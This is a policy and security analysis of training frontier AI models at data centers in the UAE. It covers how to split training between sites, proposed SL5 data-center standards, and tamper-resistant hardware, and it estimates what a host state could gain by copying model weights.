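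OpenAI may be the best example of how much a host government would fail to get if post-training were done at home. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of improvement. If that is right, a thief who took only the GPT-4o base model would have had to reproduce 18 months of work by one of the world's best AI teams. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also described a shift toward post-training, but expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once the company had learned how to scale post-training.

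Researchers disagree about how far this shift should go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared about 400 ways of dividing each compute budget, using scaling laws fitted to its experiments. More pretraining was the better use of small budgets, but the best share for reinforcement learning grew as budgets increased. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studied a much simpler mathematical model, in which pretraining always received the largest share and the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell. Neither result settles how a frontier developer should divide its compute, although the fitted scaling laws seem closer to real practice.

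As post-training takes up a larger share of the compute, a host that copies the base model is missing more, but the developer also gains less by using the foreign site. The developer can do nearly all the work abroad if post-training takes 5% of the compute, but needs almost the whole cluster at home if it takes 85%.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model has to generate long answers one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes that it runs at only 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed. At the middle of Epoch's ranges for the two kinds of training, each operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A project that used a third of its operations for reinforcement learning would therefore use about half its chip time for it.

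### Can someone else finish a base model?

Cursor's models are the closest public example of what a host might do, except that Cursor was allowed to use the weights. It took a large model that it hadn't pretrained, trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning on simulated work sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, compares the result with Kimi K2.5:

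| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

At the time, Composer 2 was competitive with leading American models on these tests. The results are weaker evidence than they look, because Cursor wrote CursorBench and trained the model for the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi's developer reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi using its own setup, which almost eliminates Composer 2's lead. Still, an outside team clearly turned another company's weights into a strong specialist product.

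Cursor also had resources that a government might lack. It built tasks that resembled its customers' work, ran a copy of its production system for the model to practice on, and could run hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers at once in a single cluster. A host that wanted a model for finding software flaws would have to build something similar, or hire people who could.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Several earlier studies argued that it mainly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a host could get some of the same benefit by running the base model many times on each problem and keeping the best answer, as long as answers are easy to check, such as by running a program's tests. But Cursor found that Composer 2 improved during training both on average and when counting only the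 best of several attempts, which suggests that it learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

A stolen base model from the current frontier would be valuable, and a capable host could probably post-train it well enough to make it useful. Matching the developer's finished model would be much harder. Post-training at home therefore seems worth doing, but the developer should assume that the host can obtain the complete base model.

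### Keeping some layers at home

A model processes text through a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A developer could keep the last few layers in the United States throughout training. The foreign GPUs would run the earlier layers and send the resulting activations to the United States. The American GPUs would run the last layers, calculate the error, and send back the gradients needed to update the earlier layers.

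The host would never have a complete model, even if it controlled every machine at the site. This is an advantage over designs that leave a working checkpoint abroad.

The traffic would be heavy but feasible. Suppose that each token produces 8,192 activations of 2 bytes each, about 16 kilobytes in all, and the run covers 17 trillion tokens in 90 days. The average flow is

17 × 10^12 × 16,384 bytes ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 36 gigabytes per second,

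or nearly 290 gigabits per second. A similar amount would have to come back as gradients. Three links of 100 gigabits per second in each direction could just about carry it. Keeping layers from the middle of the model at home would double the traffic, because the data would cross two boundaries.

Distance is a smaller problem for pretraining, because the foreign GPUs can process other batches while they wait. It is a serious problem when the model generates an answer, because each token depends on the one before. A signal takes more than a tenth of a second to travel through optical fiber from Abu Dhabi to the eastern United States and back. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, signal travel alone would add close to 20 minutes, which makes the design a poor fit for reinforcement learning. A broken cable would also stop work at both sites.

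It is unclear how hard it would be to replace the missing layers. The host could add new layers and train only those on ordinary text, leaving the stolen layers unchanged. It could also record the activations that leave the building and use them as training data. If the developer had withheld only two of 60 layers, replacing them would probably take far less compute than training a whole model.

The developer could keep more layers at home, but training a quarter of the layers would take roughly a quarter of the compute, and the home cluster would have to keep pace with the foreign one throughout the run. The developer could instead use the same chips for the last quarter of an ordinary run. This would be much simpler, but it would leave the host with a model that already works.

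Slides published by NeurIPS, a large AI conference, describe a related scheme for finished models. The owner keeps a small, "critical" part of the computation and lets others run the rest. The slides explain how a naive version fails and list counterfeiting, where an attacker builds a substitute for the secret part that produces nearly the same results, as one of the threats. A developer would want to see attempts to repair a large model with missing layers before trusting this design with a frontier run.

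### Using foreign chips to generate reinforcement-learning data

A developer could have the model attempt its reinforcement-learning tasks in Abu Dhabi and keep the machines that update the weights at home. This would make good use of a large foreign site, which would have to send back only records of the attempts.

Cursor has already done this between continents. While training Composer 2, it ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage. Each cluster then downloaded them and rebuilt the latest model, without needing a direct connection to the trainer. For a trillion-parameter model, the changes came to a few gigabytes per step, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about a second. Cursor says it chose this arrangement for scale and availability, and doesn't mention security.

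This is the worst of the four designs for protecting weights. Each cluster needs all the weights to run the model, and those weights come from the most valuable part of training. Keeping the updates small doesn't stop a thief, who can rebuild each new version from one full copy and the later updates, just as the clusters do.

The foreign site needs a fairly recent copy of the model, because the trainer's calculations depend on how likely the current model is to make the same choices as that copy. If the attempts come from a very different version, the corrections become unreliable and training can become unstable. To keep the versions close, Cursor replaced the weights while the model was in the middle of a task.

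Some methods tolerate a larger gap. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes training a small model with ordinary Apple computers on home internet connections, where some machines fall behind. A filter on individual tokens kept the training stable, and the model's success rate on new problems rose from 29% to 63%. Each Mac still needs the newest weights it can get. A delay short enough for training to work would also leave the host with a copy only slightly behind the current model.

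Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't help much either. Inference machines often store each weight in 4 bits, which reduces a trillion-parameter model to about 0.5 TB. The host would get a less exact copy, but it would still be good enough for the developer's own training.

Some of the work doesn't need secret weights. Cursor separates the GPUs that run the model from the ordinary computers where it edits files and tests programs. A developer could put the ordinary computers abroad and keep the GPUs at home, so that only commands and results crossed the border. The host could read the tasks and the model's actions, which would help it imitate the model, but it wouldn't have the weights.

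The foreign GPUs could also run an open model to generate training text. More than 8 trillion tokens of Trinity Large's training data were synthetic, mostly rephrased versions of existing material. Producing such text in Abu Dhabi would put the data at risk, but not the weights of any closed model. This is probably the safest way to use many foreign chips for training, although it may disappoint a developer that planned to train its next frontier model there.

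### Bringing the finished model back

All of these designs lose much of their value if the developer later serves the finished model from the same country. For example, a developer could pretrain in Abu Dhabi, spend months on reinforcement learning at home, and then send the finished weights back to serve customers in the region. The host would then have a second chance to copy the model, which would now include the results of the training done at home.

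Microsoft already serves closed American models from its UAE sites, and OpenAI's plans for Stargate UAE include ChatGPT. As long as companies serve their models from the host country, finishing the training at home mostly delays the host's access to the weights until the product launches. A delay of a few months may still help, because a copy loses value as better models appear.

Serving is easier to protect than training because confidential mode works well on a single server but not yet across a large cluster. It therefore makes sense to send abroad only the work that confidential mode can protect and do the rest at home. But that protection depends on hardware that someone with physical access may be able to defeat.

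To preserve the benefit of withholding, the developer has to keep its best finished weights out of the country. It could serve customers in the Gulf from data centers elsewhere, which would add a fraction of a second to each reply, much less of a problem than a delay on every token. It could also serve only smaller or older models locally, much as Google appears to do with Gemini on customers' premises. Either choice would disappoint a host that agreed to the project partly to have the best models running on its own soil, and the host could make serving those models locally a condition of its permits.

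## Designs for data centers that could resist a state

A developer that has to keep its best weights abroad can try to make the data center harder to steal from. Several US groups have published designs for data centers meant to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale. One group has drafted a standard that covers everything from walls to staff vetting. RAND has designed a data center that only runs finished models, and other researchers want to seal the weights inside a tamper-proof device. Most of these protections assume that the developer decides who can enter the building, but a host government can overrule the developer. Better chips would help most abroad, because they could protect the weights even from someone who controlled the building, but nobody appears to sell suitable ones yet.

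### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data center companies.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker from the top of RAND's scale, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The attacker also has skills years ahead of anything public and access that its state has built up over decades. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

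Developers were far from SL5 when the project began. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk, guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 or moving toward SL3. Nevo says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. The US government's guidance is less ambitious. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft, analyzes the threats and gives basic recommendations.

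Under the SL5 draft, the developer's network has no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data center, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one shouldn't expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold all the machines that handle the weights directly, including those for training and inference. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there. Researchers can't enter commands interactively in an enclave, so they do their experiments elsewhere on the network.

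The buildings follow US rules for rooms where agencies handle the most sensitive intelligence, mainly *ICD 705* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors and can't bring in wireless devices. Shielding stops radio emissions from leaving the room. Racks that process the most valuable models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

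Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and there must always be two of them. They fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, sit for interviews and go through new checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this vetting is enough, because a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government.

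### Limiting how fast data can leave

The standard's last defense against theft over the network is hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. If every other protection failed and nobody noticed, the weights would still take too long to get out. This works because the weights are much larger than the answers the model produces.

The draft leaves the actual limit to each developer. Suppose a developer wanted the theft of a trillion-parameter model, with 2 terabytes of weights, to take a year:

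16 × 10^12 bits ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 0.5 megabits per second

That is enough for roughly 15,000 tokens of plain text per second, which would serve about 300 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, or more if the enclave compressed the text. This would be enough for a research team but not for a service like ChatGPT. A thief could also shrink the weights to 4 bits each before sending them, which would cut the transfer time from a year to three months.

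To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave could delete the model's long reasoning before sending an answer, or combine many results into one. They also suggest putting machines that need a lot of data inside the enclave.

The limit of half a megabit per second makes it very hard to split training between sites. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take seven years to send out, and the design that keeps some layers at home would need more than half a million times as much bandwidth in each direction. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange their updates this way once a day. It also acknowledges that training across sites may not be feasible at all under this rule, and includes a request for better ideas.

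### What the standard asks of AI chips

Current chips do not meet the standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell, the protection of GPU memory and the checks on code depend on the CPU's TEE, and chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail exploited both weaknesses.

The proposed remedy is an accelerator, such as a GPU, whose security doesn't depend on the computer around it. The accelerator would have its own identity key and control which parts of its memory the CPU could read. The developer would encrypt the weights for that particular accelerator, which would decrypt them only after blocking the CPU's access to the memory that would hold them. It would encrypt any data again before sending it back through memory that the CPU could read. A stolen Intel key would then be of little use, because the CPU would never have the unencrypted weights or the key to decrypt them.

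The accelerators would also encrypt everything they send to each other, as Nvidia's newer systems already do within a server or rack. Finally, they would need tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores, the memory, and the small component that stores the keys. The chip could erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

An attacker who controls the CPU might still misuse permitted operations. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might send out a result. Each would be harmless alone, but an attacker could use the first to feed weights to the second. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no defense against it. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. It also doesn't require the developer to trust the CPU. Alternatively, the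 developer could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, even in combination. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

Most of the other features have to be designed into the chip before production, and hardware security takes years to develop. A developer that wants chips with these features by 2029 therefore has to persuade chipmakers to include them very soon, if it isn't already too late. The draft lists whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

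### RAND's data center for finished models

In August 2026 RAND published a design for a secure inference data center that would protect trained models at SL5. RAND says the center can be built with proven technology. The design simplifies the problem by leaving out most of what an ordinary data center does.

The presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) shows similar choices. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young started from the steps an AI data center has to perform and removed everything they could.

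| Question | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delays and interruptions |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking |
| Type of design | Custom-built for one purpose |
| Deliveries to the site | Restricted |
| People on site | As few as possible |

Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If the software can't be changed, engineers can study one small program thoroughly, and an attacker can't install a malicious update. RAND also wants mathematical proofs that the most important components do only what they should.

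RAND's design connects its parts with data diodes, devices that can physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be made from an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so with software, so a hacker who breaks into it can change the rules. If data can enter a system through a diode but has no way out, the system's secrets are safe even if a hacker controls the machines inside, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026).

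But a data center that runs inference has to send answers to users. It would need one link for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers, and a hacker inside could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The outgoing link therefore still needs strict checks and, ideally, a speed limit.

A finished model suits this design because its software and weights can stay the same for months. Training suits it much less, because the code changes often and breakdowns often require people and spare parts to go in and out. The one-way links would be less of an obstacle, since training data only has to go in and the model can stay inside until it is finished.

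Nevo also recommends starting with small pilot sites that do inference but no pretraining. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, which the US government would own and which would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions would put off many users, and recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is at an early stage, and the next step is to work out the details and build prototypes.

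### The secure weight module

A more ambitious design builds the protection into the device that holds the weights, so that security depends much less on the building. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant box that would store a model and do all of the model's computing inside. It would protect a whole model the way a hardware security module (HSM) protects a cryptographic key.

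The module would contain an accelerator that could perform only the operations needed for inference. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy data. The weights would sit in memory that the owner could write only once. Questions and answers would use a separate area, and fixed pathways between the two would keep weights from leaking out. A second circuit would monitor for anything unusual. If someone broke into the case, the module would erase its contents.

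Write-once memory also rules out training, because training changes the weights at every step. The module could protect a finished model in Abu Dhabi but not one that is still being trained.

Most of the module is still at the research stage. It needs something close to a full GPU in a sealed case, whereas HSMs contain fairly simple chips. The usual US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to take several years to reach production. They cite industry estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could stop a state, but those estimates come from a 2023 publication, so it is unclear how much of that time remains.

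Nobody has yet shown how to stop a model's answers from revealing too much. Even if the weights never left the module, someone could train another model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. The module could return less information with each answer or add a little noise, but this might make the model less useful.

The module ranked eighth in importance among the 68 projects that experts scored for the agenda, and a national strategy to deter theft by other states ranked first. The module scored only 0.03 on cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for a public library of security documents. The formula divides importance by the expected effort and by a count of existing projects, so projects this hard to build score low. The low score shouldn't matter much to a developer worried about a host state, since a library of documents can't physically protect a server from soldiers.

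### Which protections would work abroad?

The SL5 draft's list of attacks includes break-ins, hacking, disloyal insiders and sabotaged parts, but not court orders or police raids. Nevo lists armed break-ins and military takeovers, but these designs still seem intended for sites in a country whose government supports the developer.

The isolated network and the bandwidth limit would work fairly well abroad as long as the host stayed out of the secure area. Even a government that controlled every telecoms company in the country couldn't extract the weights over a connection limited to half a megabit per second. The developer could still keep its master key in the United States, because key requests use very little data. But the connection to the United States would be exposed. The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, which is practical between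 neighboring buildings, but on a longer route the host could dig up the cable. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices can protect a long-distance link against a state.

Keeping each enclave in one building would leave fewer doors to guard but put a lot of value in one place. Brookings notes that destroying the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. After Iran's attacks, Emirati officials considered spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over many sites. Under the SL5 rules, a training run could hardly span those sites, and couriers would have to carry drives between them on Emirati roads. Couriers taking the finished model home would also have to pass Emirati customs, where officers could confiscate an encrypted drive but couldn't read it without the key.

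The construction rules would be harder to follow. The host can decide which contractors get permits and which materials clear customs, and the builders could hide devices in the structure. *ICS 705-1*, a US government standard for secure intelligence facilities, requires construction surveillance technicians on projects outside the United States if the contractors lack US clearances. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes these technicians as US citizens with Top Secret clearance and construction experience who check that the builders follow the plans. A US developer could ask for similar supervision of a new building in Abu Dhabi, but it would be too late for the sites that Khazna has already built for Microsoft, and probably for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

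Shielding would still work well abroad, because it works the same way against the host as against a foreign spy. It would also matter more there, because the host could keep a listening post on the adjoining land for years. The host also controls the power supply and could look for patterns in the electricity the chips use. The standard's power conditioning should hide those patterns, but the host could still turn the electricity off, so the developer could keep the model secret but couldn't count on being able to use it.

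A more basic problem is that the alarms depend on someone responding. US rules for intelligence facilities require a response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored, but there may be nobody to call if the intruders are the police.

Staffing depends on visas from the host. To keep two people on site at all times, the developer needs at least nine people working 40 hours a week, without allowing for holidays or illness. If the host delayed a few visas, the developer would have to break the two-person rule, hire locally or close the enclave. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that AI companies couldn't rely entirely on US citizens, and the standard still has no settled way to screen other nationals or staff in foreign offices. Two-person teams are a good defense against one bribed employee, but less so against a government that can threaten both people, especially if their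 families live in the country. Keeping very few staff, as RAND prefers, would give the host fewer people to threaten but also leave fewer witnesses.

Tamper-resistant accelerators would lose the least security if used abroad. The developer could inspect and register them in the United States, and they would protect the weights no matter who controlled the building. They would still have to withstand attacks by a state laboratory, which could practice on any accelerators it managed to buy.

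Embassy-like status would help with the legal and physical weaknesses, if the host agreed to it. Saudi Arabia's draft AI law would give foreign computer systems a similar status, and Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg already keeps local officials out. The United States has strict rules for its own diplomatic buildings. ODNI's *ICD 707* provides for Americans with security clearances to be present 24 hours a day at selected sites, and an older version names US Marines as the guards. Secure intelligence rooms under an ambassador's authority must meet separate overseas standards, and agencies need State Department approval for any exception before they start building.

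These rules cover government property, and the SL5 draft doesn't propose extending them to a company's data center. They would better fit the kind of government-owned facility Nevo wants, but Nevo doesn't suggest building one abroad. The host would also have to accept armed Americans guarding a commercial site on its land, which is a lot to ask even of a close partner.

Armed guards couldn't hold off the host's army for long, but a short delay might be enough. If the stored weights are encrypted and the keys are in the United States, the guards only have to keep soldiers out until someone inside cuts power to the machines. Guards who don't answer to the host would be even more useful against covert theft, such as an attempt by a technician with a forged work order.

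## What a local copy would be worth

A covert theft might leave no trace, so a developer that trains in Abu Dhabi may never know whether the UAE has a copy of its model. How much the United States would lose if it did depends on what controlling the weights is supposed to achieve. It can mean three things:

| Kind of control | What it involves | What remains once the host has a copy |
|---|---|---|
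| Denial | Nobody else has a usable set of the weights | Nothing, for that model |
| Permission | The developer and the US government decide who may lawfully run the model | Much of it for open use, very little for secret use |
| Supply | The developer decides who gets the next model | All of it, unless the host can copy the next model too |

Meta lost only some of this control when its LLaMA models leaked in 2023. About a week after it offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could no longer keep the weights from spreading, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. The license still barred commercial use, which gave established companies a reason not to build products on the leaked weights. In July Meta released Llama 2, which was better and which most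 companies could use freely, so there was little reason to want the old files. But the largest LLaMA model had only 65 billion parameters, and a government would worry less about a license than a company would.

### How many chips a copy needs

A server with eight B300 GPUs has just enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, with about 0.3 terabytes left for the conversations in progress. Storing the weights at 8 bits would free another terabyte.

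How many people that server could handle depends on how many of its weights the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small share. Suppose this one uses 50 billion, at about two operations each, or 10^11 operations per token. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice it might reach a tenth of that, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning. It would then produce

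989 × 10^12 × 0.1 ÷ 10^11 ≈ 1,000 tokens per second.

Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, count one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*). If the same ratio holds for other Blackwell GPUs, a server with eight of them would produce 20,000 tokens per second, or 50 per second for each of 400 people. Larger uses need proportionally more:

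| Use | Tokens per second | GPUs needed, 50 billion weights per token | GPUs needed, all weights for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 conversations at once | 20,000 | 8 | 160 |
| 10,000 AI agents working nonstop | 500,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| A chatbot for 10 million people | 3.5 million at peak | 1,400 | 28,000 |

The chatbot figures assume that each person receives 10,000 tokens a day and that traffic peaks at three times its average. The chatbot would need more GPUs if it had to read long documents, and fewer if it used lower-precision arithmetic.

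A large Gulf site has far more chips than this. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s, Combs reports in *UAE ambassador promotes technology security of AI acceleration plans with US*. That is 2 kilowatts per GPU, so the first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000. The national chatbot would need 1.4% of those, or 28% if the model used all its weights for every token.

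Most of the machines on the campus will belong to American companies, which would notice if someone else were using them. But the host will have its own chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary agreement from 2025 that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026. But even a small batch might be enough for secret use, because the 10,000 agents would need 25 servers and about 400 kilowatts, which an ordinary government data center could provide.

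The chatbot would be much harder to hide. Its users could recognize the stolen model by its style and its mistakes, and the developer could send it test questions and compare the answers with its own model's. The threat of lawsuits and sanctions therefore limits this use, which needs the most chips, but does little to stop an intelligence agency from running the model in a secure facility.

### How fast a copy ages

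A stolen copy loses value because it stays the same while the developer's models improve. One measure of that loss is how cheaply other people can buy the same ability. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

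The cost falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, and by only 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, work that cost a dollar on a new frontier model would cost

$1 × (1 − 0.66)^2 ≈ $0.12

after six months. These rates vary a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

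The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading companies, because newer frontier models are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The same should apply to a stolen model. A host with a year-old copy could probably get the same work done for less by paying for a newer, smaller model. Better chips wouldn't make up the difference, since the cost of achieving a given score has fallen about six times as fast as the cost of computing.

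But a government that steals weights probably wants a model that the developer can't monitor or switch off, rather than a way to save money. A subscription to a newer American model doesn't provide that. It makes more sense to compare the stolen weights with open models, which the host can download without stealing anything. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer GPU a year or less behind the frontier. Larger open models, which need a server, presumably trail by less. According to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance.

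A stolen frontier model would therefore give the host something it couldn't download until perhaps four months to a year after the model's release. If the host copied the model during training, it would also have that advantage in the months before release.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If so, a stolen copy of one would lose value faster compared with the newest American models, since a year-old copy is now about as far behind as a two-year-old copy used to be. But if the developers of open models haven't sped up as much, they will take longer to match the stolen model, and it would lose value more slowly compared with their free models.

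A local copy also loses value faster for some uses than for others. A model that finds software flaws is worth less once defenders have a better model and have fixed the flaws the old one can find. A model that reads intercepted messages and flags critics of the government is about as useful two years later, because the messages are no harder to interpret.

### Distillation as another way to get the ability

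The host could distill the model to get much of its capability without stealing the weights. Egan writes that distillation can produce a comparable model with a fraction of the compute, and that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how for R1, gained through distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley. Training on other models' answers also contributed to Olmo 3's large gains in mathematics.

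Even without any borrowing, the compute needed for a given level of ability also falls, halving about every eight months according to research Egan cites. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25, two years from now. A host with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs might not even have to wait, since at 35% of their top speed they could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A Gulf state with a large site is short mainly of data, methods and people who know how to use them, and stolen weights would give it the results of all three.

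Distillation has drawbacks that copying the weights doesn't. The developer can limit the number of requests, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts. A distilled model also tends to be weakest on tasks that its training questions didn't cover. But withholding the weights from a government won't stop it from gaining similar capabilities for long.

A host with a copy of the weights can distill the model under ideal conditions. It can generate as many answers as its chips allow, read all of the reasoning and see the probability the model gave to every possible token. It could then train an Emirati model on this material and present it as its own work. The UAE's models performed poorly when CSIS visited, so a sudden jump to the frontier would look suspicious, but theft would be much harder to prove than if the copied weights were running on a public website.

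### What the United States would still control

The best argument that control would still matter is that a host government caught copying the weights could lose access to the next model, which it wants too. It would also lose the engineers who fix faults and the software that lets a model work as an agent. The faster models improve, the more it would lose.

A stolen copy becomes outdated only if the theft has stopped. If the developer keeps training or serving its newest models at the same site, unaware that the host has found a way in, the host can copy each new version, and its copy would never be more than a few weeks old. The developer can keep control of the next model only by keeping it somewhere the host can't reach. If it trains that model at home, the host's copy starts to fall behind, even if the developer never discovered the theft or accused the host.

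The host would also need foreign hardware to use its copy at a large scale. Lawfare argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips in quantity, so Washington can ask for commitments in return. China is not yet an easy substitute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Dependence on imports limits what the host can do with a copy over several years, but it does little to stop the host from using a few dozen servers that are already running.

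Misuse would also be risky if someone could trace it. A government that attacked American banks with a stolen American model could expect retaliation for both the attack and the theft. A state that sold access to the model would have to find customers willing to risk US sanctions. Washington no longer has an export control specifically for weights, so it would rely on trade-secret law, contracts and sanctions. These might still work well against a company with assets in the United States, and G42 is supposed to become an American company.

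The host would be much harder to punish for using a copied model to spy at home, because the victims would be under its own jurisdiction and outsiders might never learn which model its security services had used.

### What nobody could get back

Once the host has copied the weights, the developer can't make the copy useless, as it could with a stolen password by changing it. It also can't confirm that the host has deleted the copy, because an inspector can check that one drive is empty but can't rule out others. The copy fits on one drive, so the host could easily give it to a friendly government or trade it for something it needs. The weights could then reach China, which is what US officials wanted the security rules in the Gulf to prevent.

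The copy would also come with few working safeguards. When someone uses a model through the developer's service, separate programs can check the questions and answers, and staff can close accounts that seem to belong to criminals. These protections are not in the weights, so a thief would not be bound by them. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it. A government that can run a trillion-parameter model should also be able to do that training.

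A copied model's commercial value is likely to fall faster than the danger it poses. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model comes out. The danger might fall as vaccines or screening improve. The copy might also matter less if open models offer the same help to everyone, but that would increase the overall danger.

### Could a copy improve itself?

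The discussion so far assumes that the copy stays as it is, but if a model can do AI research, the host could have it design better training methods, test them on local chips and help train a successor. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that many countries with plenty of chips would still lack the talent to train competitive frontier models. Just Security makes a similar point about G42, and cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country. A model that could do some of the researchers' work would make this shortage less of an obstacle.

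METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on whether current models can speed up AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

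METR's evidence has two large gaps. Much of it comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the results may not carry over to messier work. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The redacted material might show what a government with only the weights could not do.

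Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3 times. Suppose, for example, that methods used to provide half of all progress. Doubling the total would then mean tripling their contribution:

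0.5 + 0.5 = 1

1.5 + 0.5 = 2

Finding better methods takes labor, meaning the work of people and AI models, and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that progress without extra compute takes nine times the labor. Cotra also accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

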